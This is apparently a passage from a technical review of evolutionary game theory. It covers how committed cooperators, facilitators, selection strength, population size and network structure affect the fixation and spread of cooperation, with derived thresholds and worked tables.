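The second part is the pull of the committed players when payoffs have no effect. It is positive and is the same at every mix. Let F_min be the lowest value of F between x = 0 and x = 1. If F_min is negative, the whole expression stays positive as long as w is below

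w_c = m(1 + m) / [m(1 + m) − F_min].

If F_min is not negative, the takeover regime applies at every w, and w_c is 1. Nakajima and Masuda derive the threshold separately for games in which F is lowest at x = 1 and games in which it is lowest at an intermediate x.

Since m(1 + m) is positive whenever there are committed players, w_c is positive for every payoff matrix. Sufficiently weak selection therefore always brings the time down to N ln N.

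For the Prisoner's Dilemma, F is lowest at x = 1, where it equals (1 + m)(1 + m − T). The formula then reduces to w_c = m/(T − 1), which is 0.5 for T = 1.2 and m = 0.1. The other games in the paper work the same way:

| Game | w_c | Example | m = 0.01 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1, 0, T, 0) | m/(T − 1) | T = 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Donation game | m/[m − m × benefit + (1 + m) × cost] | Benefit 3, cost 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
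| Snowdrift (β − 0.5, β − 1, β, 0) | 2m/(1 + 3m − 2mβ) | β = 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Coordination (a, 0, 0, a) | 8m(m + 1)/[a(1 − 4m − 4m²) + 8m(m + 1)] | a = 1 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

(The printed formula for the donation game lacks the m in front of the benefit. The version here follows from the general threshold and agrees with the paper's own condition for when w_c reaches 1.)

With enough committed cooperators, cooperation takes over quickly at any strength of selection. This requires 20 committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, and about 21 in the coordination game.

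### Where the two models agree and where they part

The condition w < m/(T − 1) is Masuda's condition T < 1 + m/w rearranged, so the two models have the same boundary in the limit of large N. On the weak-selection side of that boundary, both models reach full cooperation fairly quickly.

Under strong selection, the infinite model predicts a permanent mixture, while the finite population stays near that mixture for a time and then becomes fully cooperative. In the snowdrift game without committed players, either strategy could win when the mixture broke down, but here the infinite model can only understate the final level of cooperation.

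In small populations the boundary itself also moves a little. Cooperators don't benefit from their own help, so the last defector is more likely to convert than to be copied only if

M > w[1 + (N − 1)(T − 1)].

With T = 1.2 and m = 0.1, this requires w below 0.36 for ten ordinary players, 0.48 for 100 and 0.498 for 1,000.

How much the disagreement matters depends on γ. In the mixture regime it is the area under a logarithm between the stable mixture x* and full cooperation:

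γ = ∫ ln(chance of losing a cooperator ÷ chance of gaining one) dx, from x* to 1.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 1, the ratio inside the logarithm is Tx/(x + m). With T = 1.2 and m = 0.1, it equals 1 at x* = 0.5, and the integral from there to 1 is 0.0264. The table gives the result for several selection strengths, together with the factor e^(γN):

| w | Cooperators among ordinary players, infinite model | γ | Factor at N = 100 | At N = 500 | At N = 1,000 |
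|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 0.0012 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 0.0044 | 1.6 | 9 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.0264 | 14 | 540,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ |

These factors leave out √N and a constant, so they are not times. For w = 1, Nakajima and Masuda found that 400√N × e^(γN) steps fits the exact values well. This gives about 560 generations for 100 ordinary players and nearly ten million for 500. The "permanent" mixture therefore describes the larger group well but not the smaller one, which would become fully cooperative within a few hundred generations.

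Just above the threshold w_c, the time grows exponentially with N, but the slowdown is small unless the population is large. At w = 0.6, the exponential factor is only about 3 in a population of 1,000, but it reaches 100,000 at around 10,000 players. Close to w_c, γ is roughly proportional to the square of w − w_c, so at twice the distance from the threshold, the slowdown becomes noticeable in a population about a quarter the size.

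The number of committed cooperators has an equally strong effect. When w = 1 and there are 100 ordinary players, the factor falls from about 1,200 with five committed cooperators to 14 with ten and 1.8 with fifteen.

### Why selection strength changes the regime

Without committed players, changing the selection strength w rescales the payoff differences a − c and b − d but keeps their signs. Antal and Scheuring's growth classes depend only on these signs, so weaker selection can't move a coexistence game out of the slow class, and the selection strength above which fixation is slow falls in proportion to 1/N.

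Committed players pull the population towards cooperation, and this pull isn't scaled by w. When w is small enough, the pull exceeds the effect of payoffs at every mix of strategies, whether the population has a hundred members or a million. The threshold w_c therefore doesn't change as N grows, provided that m stays fixed. If the number of committed players is fixed instead, m shrinks towards zero as N grows, and so does w_c.

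In the snowdrift game (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0) at w = 0.1, with 10,000 ordinary players and no committed cooperators, the lifetime of the mixture contains the factor of about 10⁵⁴ given earlier. With 1,000 committed cooperators, w_c is 0.2, so the game is in the takeover regime and all ordinary players cooperate after roughly 120 generations, even if they all start as defectors.

### Imperfect commitment and other update rules

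Real enthusiasts may not always cooperate, so in a variant of Masuda's model, a committed player whose turn it is to update cooperates with probability p and otherwise copies someone, as an ordinary player does. With w = 0.1, nearly everyone still cooperated, even at T = 2.5, unless p and the density of committed players were both small. With w = 1 and T = 1.5, cooperation of around 40% was common. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 made little difference, but the results were sensitive to the density of committed players.

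These results are for infinite populations, and Nakajima and Masuda left the finite case for later work. If p is above zero, full cooperation would still be the only state that a finite population cannot leave, because no defectors remain to be copied. How much imperfect commitment delays full cooperation is a separate question.

The results also hold under a different update rule. Masuda obtained similar levels of cooperation when two random players compare payoffs and one may imitate the other. Nakajima and Masuda proved that a threshold also exists when fitness is exp(β × payoff), where β is the selection strength. For T = 1.2 and m = 0.1, the condition becomes β(T − 1) < ln(1 + m), or β below 0.48, close to the earlier 0.5.

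The two rules differ more when selection is strong. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used pairwise imitation, with an imitation probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff gain)). In a snowdrift-type game at β = 10, they found that adding committed cooperators made ordinary players cooperate less, because defectors exploited the committed ones. For the payoffs (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0) and m = 0.1, their equation gives 47% cooperators among the ordinary players, down from 50%, while the Moran version at w = 1 gives 60%. In the Moran version, a payoff difference of 0.5 makes a defector at most about 1.5 times as fit when nearly everyone cooperates, but under imitation at β = 10 it changes the odds of copying by a factor of nearly 150.

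### Facilitators who help only cooperators

A committed cooperator helps defectors as much as cooperators and promotes cooperation mainly by being copied. Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, instead considered players called facilitators, who give the benefit of cooperation only to cooperators and are never copied.

Let z be the facilitators' share of everybody and x the cooperators' share. In the donation game, a cooperator in a large population earns benefit × (x + z) − cost, and a defector earns benefit × x. The difference is

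benefit × z − cost,

whatever the value of x. In an infinite population, cooperators therefore take over if z is larger than the cost-to-benefit ratio and die out if it is smaller. Unlike the condition for committed cooperators, this one doesn't involve selection strength.

In a finite population, facilitators only change the odds. Defectors can still win for good, because once the last cooperator is gone, there is nobody left to copy. Mobilia's formula gives the following chances for a population of 200 with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, if cooperators and defectors start in equal numbers:

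| Facilitators | Infinite population | Chance that cooperators take over, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperators die out | 0.003% |
| 8% | Cooperators die out | 9% |
| 12% | Cooperators take over | 80% |

A minority of committed cooperators making up 8% of the population is below the 10% threshold, but it still raises cooperators' chance of success about 3,000-fold. At 12%, success is certain in the infinite model, but one in five finite populations still ends in defection.

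A single cooperator has worse prospects. Under weak selection in a large population, it is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if benefit × (z − r)(1 − z) is larger than 1/N, where z is the fraction of facilitators, r is the cost-to-benefit ratio and N is the population size. With 12% facilitators, this condition holds once the population reaches about 57 players. In a population of 500, a single cooperator then takes over 1.8% of the time, about eight times as often as a neutral mutant. Mobilia also found that facilitators increase the time either side takes to win.

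The donation game has a single threshold because cooperating costs the same against either kind of partner. Mobilia (2013), in *Evolutionary games with facilitators*, let the payoff for mutual defection vary and extended the analysis to the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperation is best if both players choose it. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has two thresholds. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.2 and a payoff of −0.1 for mutual defection, cooperators can invade an infinite population once facilitators exceed 11%, but they eliminate defectors only above 20%. Cooperators and defectors coexist between these values. With a higher payoff for mutual defection, the intermediate range can instead lead to either of two outcomes, depending on the starting share of cooperators.

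Whether committed cooperators or facilitators are more effective depends on how closely players follow payoffs, which β measures. If the benefit is 1, the cost is 0.1 and fitness is exponential, committed cooperators bring about a quick takeover when they make up more than 1 − e^(−β × cost) of the population. This threshold is 1% at β = 0.1, 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 10, whereas the threshold for facilitators is 10% at every β.

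*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) reports simulations that fit this pattern. It compares two kinds of artificial agent in a finite population of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everyone, while "discriminatory" agents favour cooperators. Under weak selection, the Samaritans produced more cooperation, even in smaller numbers, because defectors met more cooperators to copy. Under strong selection, the discriminatory agents did better because imitation then magnified the payoff advantage they gave cooperators.

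### Gradual change and critical mass

Researchers who study social change often look for a critical mass, a share of committed people above which a whole population suddenly switches. Whether such a switch occurs depends on the regime that the committed players end.

In the mixture regime, adding committed players moves the stable mixture smoothly towards full cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 and w = 1, the share of cooperators among ordinary players is m/(T − 1), so it rises linearly from 0 to 100% as m goes from 0 to 0.2, the threshold for full cooperation.

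In the regime with two outcomes, the population stays at a mixture with few cooperators as m rises, until that mixture meets the unstable one and both disappear, leaving full cooperation as the only outcome. In the coordination game (1, 0, 0, 1) with w = 1, this happens at m = 0.207. About 15% of ordinary players cooperate just below that threshold, and all of them cooperate just above it.

In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations with 10,000 players, the stag hunt switched abruptly to cooperation when committed players reached about 15%, while committed players had little effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift-type game. The critical mass in the stag hunt also depended on the strength of selection, β. In one infinite-population example, it was about 0.4 committed players per ordinary player at β = 10 and less than 0.1 at β = 1. At β = 100 there was no switch, and the result still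 depended on the starting share of cooperators.

Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, derived infinite-population thresholds for games in which a player earns α against its own kind and 1 − α against the other kind, and compared them with fixation times in a population of 100. They count committed players as a share of the whole population, and after conversion their thresholds match those of Nakajima and Masuda. For the coexistence game with α = 0.4, the threshold is one third, and fixation time falls smoothly as the committed share passes it. For the coordination game with α = 0.9, the threshold is about 15%, and fixation time rises steeply below it. At N = 100, one could therefore locate the threshold from fixation times alone in the coordination game but not in the coexistence game.

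Kitching and colleagues also found that committed players cannot always make full cooperation stable. All the models so far assume that the chance of copying a group is proportional to its size. Suppose instead that a group's influence grows as its share of the population raised to a power q. If q is below 1, small groups have more influence than their size would give them under proportional copying, and the last few defectors become very persuasive. Full cooperation is then unstable in an infinite population, however many committed cooperators there are and however weak selection is. The guarantee that weak selection leads to a quick takeover therefore depends on proportional copying. That assumption is open to doubt, since Kitching and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané with powers of about 0.24 and 0.46, and language research with a power of 1.31.

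Experiments on critical mass have mostly concerned conventions, such as agreeing on a name for something. Conventions resemble coordination games, so the models predict an abrupt switch. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which the critical mass was about 25%, according to a calibrated model. Figures from other studies in that review range from 3.5% to 40%, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as typical of Centola's work.

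There is little reason to expect the required share of committed players to be the same in every case. In the coordination game (1, 0, 0, 1), they must make up 17% of the whole population at w = 1 but only 7% at w = 0.5, and other payoffs give other values. The share varies even more in groups of language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which of two names it was already biased toward.

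Selection strength has an especially large effect in a study of fairness. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. The model had 100 human proposers, who offered either 50% or 10%, and 100 human receivers, plus artificial receivers that always refused the low offer. At a selection strength of β = 0.1, one artificial receiver was enough for fair offers and high demands to prevail among the humans, but at β = 100, about 58 were needed.

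Song and colleagues' figure of 58 assumes that only a rare mutation can start a change once all human receivers accept low offers. Under their own copying rule, however, a human could also imitate a committed receiver. If that route counts, a single committed receiver is eventually enough to make all human receivers strict at any selection strength, just as a single committed cooperator is in Nakajima and Masuda's model. In that case, the figure reflects how strongly selection resists the change more than whether the change can happen.

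## Cooperation on networks: what population size does to the benefit-to-cost rule

Selection never favours cooperators in the donation game in a mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If players instead meet only their neighbours on a network, selection can favour cooperation, provided the benefit is large enough. The benefit required depends on how many neighbours each player has and, in small networks, on the size of the population.

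Suppose that N players each occupy one node of a network and have k neighbours. Everyone plays the donation game with every neighbour and earns the average payoff, so a cooperator pays the cost and gives each neighbour 1/k of the benefit. Under death-birth updating, one step goes as follows:

1. One player dies, and payoffs have no influence on which.
2. The dead player's k neighbours compete for the empty node, with chances proportional to their fitness.
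3. The winner's offspring fills the node and has its parent's strategy.

The same process can describe social learning, in which a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, more often a successful one.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues published a simple rule for this process in 2006. In a large population under weak selection, selection favours cooperation if

benefit/cost > k.

With ten neighbours, a cooperator must provide a benefit more than ten times the cost of cooperating. The original derivation used pair approximation, which tracks the strategies of neighbouring pairs but not larger patterns. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, note that this method is inexact in general, but exact methods later gave the same result.

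### How clustering produces the rule

Offspring settle next to their parents, so players with the same strategy form clusters. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, explain the rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty node. Not counting the player who died, who neighboured both, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour adds benefit/k to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating reduces it by the full cost. The cooperator therefore has the better chance of filling the node under the rule's condition, that benefit/k exceeds the cost.

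The advantage is one neighbour whatever k is, which is a third of a player's contacts when k is 3 but only a tenth when k is 10.

Clustering alone is not enough for selection to favour cooperation. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator therefore competes with the immediate neighbours it helps, and Allen and Nowak report that selection never favours cooperation in this case. Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of an empty node compete to place offspring there, so a cooperator competes with players two steps away but still helps those one step away.

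### The correction for small networks

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived a condition for any population size. Their proof covers networks so symmetric that any two players could swap places without changing the pattern of connections. Selection favours cooperation if

benefit/cost > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

When N is much larger than k, the right side is close to k. For k = 10 it gives:

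| N | Benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 11 |
| 100 | 12.3 |
| 50 | 16 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 22 | 100 |
| 20 or fewer | No ratio is large enough |

In a network of N players with k neighbours each, the benefit-to-cost threshold exceeds k by a fraction of 2(k − 1)/(N − 2k). It falls within 10% of k only when the population is at least roughly 22 times the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours, for example, a benefit of 11 times the cost satisfies the large-population rule, but selection opposes cooperation if the network has fewer than 200 players.

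The effect of population size on the benefit-to-cost rule depends on how large the population (N) is relative to each player's number of neighbours (k). When each player has three neighbours, cooperation needs a ratio above only 3.4 among 36 players, but above 6 among ten.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the condition to networks in which some connections are stronger than others, as long as everyone's connections add up to the same total. In these networks, k is replaced by an "effective degree", which measures a player's number of neighbours after accounting for how unevenly the player divides its time among them. In one of the paper's networks, 30 players have 5.6 neighbours on average but an effective degree of about 2.5, so the benefit-to-cost threshold is about 2.8. People with many acquaintances can therefore support cooperation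 if they spend most of their time with a few of them.

When all connections count equally but some players have many more connections than others, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation tends to be higher than the average number of neighbours. Meng and colleagues found that it can fall below that average if well-connected players update their strategies less often. Once such a player cooperates, it stays cooperative long enough for many neighbours to copy it.

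### Why a small network cancels the benefit

Allen and colleagues measured how alike two players are by tracing their family lines back to a common ancestor. The longer this takes, the less likely the two are to share a strategy. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the average times for players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. When everyone has k neighbours, these are

T₁ = N − 1, T₂ = N − 2, T₃ = N + N/k − 3.

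(T₂ is smaller than T₁ because a two-step walk sometimes returns to its start.) The condition then follows in three steps:

1. A cooperator competes with players two steps away, who pay the cost only if they cooperate too. Its disadvantage is proportional to cost × T₂.
2. The help it gives improves a neighbour's chance of filling empty nodes, at the expense of that neighbour's competitors, who are two steps further on. This promotes cooperation only if the neighbour is more likely to be a cooperator than those competitors are. The advantage is proportional to benefit × (T₃ − T₁).
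3. Selection favours cooperation if the advantage is larger, which means benefit × (N/k − 2) > cost × (N − 2).

In a large network, players three steps away are less closely related to the cooperator than its neighbours are, but in a small one, three steps can lead almost anywhere, including back to the cooperator's other neighbours. With 20 players and ten neighbours each, T₁ and T₃ are both 19. The neighbour and its competitors are then equally related to the cooperator, so help only moves offspring between equally close relatives, with no net benefit to offset the cost.

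With fewer than 20 players, a player is more closely related to its neighbour's competitors than to the neighbour itself. Allen and colleagues note that selection can then favour spite, in which a player harms its neighbours at a cost to itself. If everyone is everyone's neighbour (k = N − 1), the condition becomes cost + benefit/(N − 1) < 0, which matches the earlier result for mixed populations.

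A small network is not always worse for cooperators than a large mixed population, however. For a general game (a, b, c, d), Allen and colleagues found that cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors if

sa + b > c + sd, with s = (k + 1 − 4k/N)/(k − 1).

In a mixed population, s is (N − 2)/N. For the earlier game (3.1, 1.02, 3, 1) under weak selection, the smallest population that meets this condition is 36 players in a mixed population and 16 on a network where each player has ten neighbours.

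In the donation game, this comparison gives the same threshold as the comparison with a neutral mutant, as Taylor, Day and Wild point out. Other games can have two thresholds. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, give a large-network condition for beating a neutral mutant that can be written as

3k(a − d) > (2k² − 2k − 1)(d − b) + (k² − k + 1)(c − a).

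As k grows, the terms in k² dominate and the condition turns into the one-third rule.

### How weak selection has to be

*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (2016) states the assumption behind these results, which is that the network and N are fixed and w is then made small enough. Selection weakens first in this order of limits, so Nw is small too. The correction for small networks is therefore separate from the effects of a large Nw and remains however weak selection becomes.

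A first-order formula in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2023) gives the size of the effect. When everyone has k neighbours, a single cooperator's chance of takeover, as a multiple of 1/N, is approximately

1 + (w/2)[benefit × (N/k − 2) − cost × (N − 2)].

Suppose 100 players have ten neighbours each, cooperation has a cost of 1, and the selection intensity w is 0.0001. With a benefit of 15, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is only 0.11% higher than a neutral mutant's. With a benefit of 11, it is 0.05% lower.

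No comparable formula is known for stronger selection on networks in general. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that predicting the outcome is then PSPACE-complete, which means that an efficient method for all large networks is very unlikely to exist. Simulations suggest that weak-selection formulas can remain accurate somewhat beyond the range they assume. Taylor, Day and Wild simulated networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each, and set the cost at 10% of baseline fitness. Their formula accurately predicted which benefits let cooperation spread, even though N times the cost was as high as 2. Meng and colleagues also found good agreement with weak-selection theory in networks of about 100 players at a selection strength of 0.01, where Nw is about 1.

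A ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, allows an exact calculation at any selection strength. A single cooperator's descendants always form one unbroken block there, so the fixation formula for mixed populations still works with the ring's own chances of gaining and losing a cooperator. Let fitness be e^(w × payoff). Once there are at least three cooperators and three defectors, the chance that the block shrinks, divided by the chance that it grows, is

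e^(−w(benefit/2 − cost)).

This is below 1 exactly when benefit/cost is above 2, for any w. The large-population rule for k = 2 therefore still determines whether an established block tends to grow or shrink under selection, even when Nw is large.

The block has to form first, though, and a lone cooperator pays the cost without receiving any help. For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, these are its chances of takeover as multiples of 1/N:

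| w | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 41 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 119 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

At any fixed selection strength w, a single cooperator's chance of taking over levels off as the ring grows, while the chance under neutral drift keeps falling. Selection therefore favours cooperation in a large enough ring if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 2. In a ring of a given size, however, cooperation is no longer favoured when selection is strong enough, because the first cooperator hardly ever reproduces.

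### Public goods games on any network

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, replaced pairwise help with contributions to a shared pool. Every player organises a group of itself and its neighbours, and also joins the groups its neighbours organise. In each group, cooperators contribute the same amount to the pool, a factor r multiplies the total, and all members share the result equally. A player's payoff is its average across all its groups.

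Wang and Su derived the value of r above which selection favours cooperation on any network with equally strong connections. This threshold is accurate for weak selection. As in the donation game, it is calculated from the times at which family lines meet, and it can be computed efficiently even for irregular networks.

The star, a hub connected to many outer players, has a threshold of r = 4 under death-birth updating at every population size. The hub's payoff never affects the outcome, because the hub has no competitors when an outer player dies. When the hub dies, the outer players compete with each other. They all receive the same share of the hub's pool, so a cooperator differs from a defector only in paying the cost in two groups and getting back r/2 times the cost of one contribution from its own two-player group. It therefore earns more than a defector if r exceeds 4. In the donation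 game, by contrast, selection never favours cooperation on a star.

On more regular networks, population size matters again. Allen and colleagues also derived a condition for benefits that spread over several steps. Applied to this game on a symmetric network, it gives

r > (N − 2)(k + 1)² / [N(k + 3 + k²p) − 2(k + 1)²],

where p is the chance that a three-step random walk ends where it started. On a square lattice with four neighbours each, the threshold is 3.6 in a very large population and 4.6 with 25 players. With eight neighbours, it is 5.8 in a very large population, which matches Wang and Su's value, and 6.4 with 100 players. Triangles of mutual neighbours increase p and so make cooperation easier. The condition for the donation game has no such term.

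Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under death-birth updating, 51.5% of them cannot support cooperation in the donation game, however large the benefit. This is unsurprising given the correction for small networks. In an eight-player network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the benefit must exceed three times the cost if each player has two neighbours and nine times the cost if each has three. With four or more neighbours, no benefit is enough. In the public goods game, only the fully connected networks cannot support cooperation.

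Part of this difference comes from the game, since contributors receive a share of their own contributions. If r exceeds the group size, contributors get back more than they put in, and there may be no dilemma. Wang and Su acknowledge this, but point out that cooperation still fails on fully connected networks when r exceeds N. Everyone receives the same share of every pool on these networks, so defectors always earn more than cooperators.

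The donation game's condition for cooperation can be demanding in a small population. In a real network of 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, the average tribe has 7.25 connections, close to the limit of N/2 = 8. Cooperation on this network requires a benefit of at least 169 times the cost in the donation game, while in the public goods game it requires an r of about 13 to 17, depending on the update rule and on how payoffs are combined.

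### Networks of communities

Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, modelled another kind of structure, in which communities rarely mix. Each player shares a home with a fixed number of others and occasionally visits neighbouring places, and everyone at the same place plays a game together. In the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma, a group version of the donation game, each cooperator pays a cost to produce a reward that the other members of its group share.

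When players almost never leave home, a member of a community of Q players regularly meets Q − 1 others. The condition under death-birth updating is then the one for small networks, with k = Q − 1. For 12 players, it gives:

| Communities | Threshold for reward/cost with 12 players | With very many communities |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four of 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Three of 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Two of 6 | 25 | 5 |
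| One of 12 | No reward is enough | – |

If there are at least two communities, selection favours cooperation when the reward is large enough. Communities of two are especially favourable to cooperation because, when one member dies, the other nearly always supplies the replacement, so a defector gains nothing from earning more than its partner.

Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, compared networks of communities with a mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to be at any place. In the mixed population, selection never favours cooperation in the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can if the game is changed so that cooperators also share in the rewards they produce. With an average of Q players per place, the ratio of reward to cost in the changed game must exceed Q/(1 − e^(−Q)) in a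 large mixed population, but only Q/2 in isolated communities under death-birth updating. For Q = 2, these thresholds are 2.3 and 1. Some games therefore support cooperation without population structure, so cooperation in a structured population is not in itself evidence that the structure caused it.

These conditions assume that Nw tends to zero. Pires and Broom specify this in their 2026 paper because the relation between w and N can create or remove finite-population effects, a point they take from their 2022 analysis of two-player games.

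They also calculated takeover probabilities for 12 players at w = 0.4, where Nw is 4.8, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. In the Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma with players who rarely left home, selection favoured cooperators in six communities of two but not in four communities of three. This agrees with the weak-selection thresholds for the reward-to-cost ratio, which are 1 for communities of two and 2.5 for communities of three. When players spent more time away from home, the cooperators' chance of taking over fell towards zero.

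## Contributions to a public good: small mutations and stronger selection

In the multiplayer snowdrift game, each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a shared benefit. Unlike in the two-player version, a mutation can therefore change a contribution by a tiny amount. Selection on such a mutation is weak even if fitness equals payoff, because mutants and residents behave almost identically.

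Biologists usually analyse such games in an infinite population and check only whether a rare mutant would earn less than the residents. If so, they infer that selection also opposes the mutant's takeover in any large enough finite population. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, showed that no population size makes this inference safe in general.

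### When a contribution counts as stable

Groups of n players form at random. A player who contributes y to a group whose contributions add up to T earns B(T) − C(y), where B is the benefit that every member receives and C is the player's own cost. If all residents contribute y, the infinite-population test has two parts:

- **B′(ny) = C′(y).** A slightly larger contribution adds as much benefit as cost, so a small change in either direction has no first-order effect on the player's payoff.
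- **B″(ny) < C″(y).** The remaining second-order effect is negative, so a rare mutant earns less than the residents whether it contributes slightly more or slightly less.

B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes with total contributions. It is negative when returns diminish and positive when they increase, as in a project that pays off mainly near completion. C″ is the corresponding rate for the cost.

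In a population of N players, B′ and B″ are multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), because a contributor also helps n − 1 of its N − 1 competitors.

This approach, called adaptive dynamics, is still common. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) uses the growth rate of a rare mutant to classify contributions on networks. It also distinguishes two kinds of stability, because a contribution that resists rare mutants need not be one that gradual evolution leads to. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, gradual evolution can lead a population to an intermediate contribution that doesn't resist mutants, and the population then splits into full contributors and non-contributors.

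### How a losing mutant can be favoured

Suppose a share x of a large population contributes y + h instead of y. If y passes the first part of the test, a mutant's payoff minus a resident's is approximately

(h²/2) × [B″ − C″ + 2(n − 1)B″x].

With increasing returns, this difference grows as mutants spread. A mutant who contributes more gains more from doing so if others in its group also contribute more, and one who contributes less loses less if others also contribute less. If C″ is between B″ and (2n − 1)B″, mutants earn less than residents when rare and more when common. To this order, the game between mutants and residents is therefore a pairwise coordination game, like the one between tit-for-tat and constant defection.

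Molina and Earn proved that selection opposes a rare mutant but favours its fixation, for small enough h, if B″ is positive and

1 < (N − 1)/(N − n) × C″/B″ < 1 + 2(n − 1)/N.

The proof covers what the paper calls symmetric birth-death processes. In these processes, the number of mutants changes by at most one per step, and the odds of gaining rather than losing a mutant depend only on the payoff difference.

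The main example has groups of five in a population of 200. The benefit is the square of the total contribution, and the cost of contributing y is 2y + 1.0093y². The middle term of the condition is then 1.03 and the upper limit is 1.04. The residents contribute 0.2571, slightly more than the 0.2506 that is stable in an infinite population.

For a mutant whose contribution differs by 0.04 in either direction, the payoff differences are:

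| Number of mutants | Mutant's payoff minus resident's |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000047 |
| 2 | +0.000016 |
| 199 | +0.0125 |

A lone mutant earns less than the residents, but two or more mutants earn more. If the ratio of the chance of losing a mutant to the chance of gaining one is e^(−payoff difference), a single mutant takes over with probability 0.71%, compared with 0.5% for a neutral one. Molina and Earn confirmed the effect with ten million simulations for each mutant contribution they tested.

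### Choosing the game before or after the population size

Molina and Earn show that for every population size there is a game for which the usual inference fails. This is weaker than showing that the inference fails for one particular game at every population size. For a given quadratic game, their upper limit, 1 + 2(n − 1)/N, falls towards 1 as N grows, while C″/B″ stays the same. In the example, the condition stops holding at about 420 players. Molina and Earn therefore leave open how symmetric birth-death processes affect such a game in larger populations.

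The weighted sum behind the one-third rule answers this question. Their proof requires mutants to earn more than residents as soon as there are two of them, which is stricter than necessary. Counting the payoff difference at i mutants N − i times, as before, shows that selection favours the fixation of small mutations whenever

(N − 1)/(N − n) × C″/B″ < (2n + 1)/3.

For groups of five the limit is 3.67, and it doesn't shrink as N grows. So in the example, if the mutation is small enough, selection opposes rare mutants but favours their fixation in every population of seven or more.

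How small h must be depends on N, so the order of the limits matters here too. If h stays at 0.04 while N grows, selection against rare mutants eventually prevents them from taking over, as in the tit-for-tat game. But in this example, the mutant is less likely to take over than a neutral one only when there are more than roughly 800 million players.

### When the inference holds, and when the process decides

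The inference is safe if mutants earn less than residents at every mix. As with dominance in pairwise games, it is enough to check the two ends. For a rare mutant, the stability test already does this. For the last remaining resident, Molina and Earn's condition in a large population is

(2n − 1)B″ < C″.

If this holds, selection opposes both the invasion and the fixation of small mutations in every sufficiently large population, under any selection process. A selection process here is any random process without further mutation in which the type with the higher average payoff is expected to increase.

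Diminishing returns always satisfy this condition, because a negative B″ makes mutants do even worse as they spread. The usual inference can therefore fail only if returns are increasing at the residents' level of contribution.

If (2n − 1)B″ is larger than C″, mutants earn less at some mixes and more at others. Molina and Earn proved that some selection processes then favour fixation and others oppose it, however large the population is. The process matters because it determines how much weight each mix receives.

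For example, in groups of five with C″/B″ = 3.3, mutants out-earn residents once they make up about 29% of the population. That is below the one-third threshold for the Moran process but above the one-quarter threshold given earlier for highly unequal reproduction. Selection therefore favours their fixation in the Moran process and opposes it when reproduction is that unequal.

For groups of five in a large population with increasing returns, the possibilities are:

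| C″/B″ | Rare mutants | Fixation of small mutations | Gradual evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Favoured | Favoured under every process | Leads away from y |
| 1 to 3.67 | Opposed | Favoured under the Moran process, opposed under some others | Leads away from y |
| 3.67 to 5 | Opposed | Opposed under the Moran process, favoured under some others | Leads away from y |
| 5 to 9 | Opposed | Opposed under the Moran process, favoured under some others | Leads towards y |
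| Above 9 | Opposed | Opposed under every process | Leads towards y |

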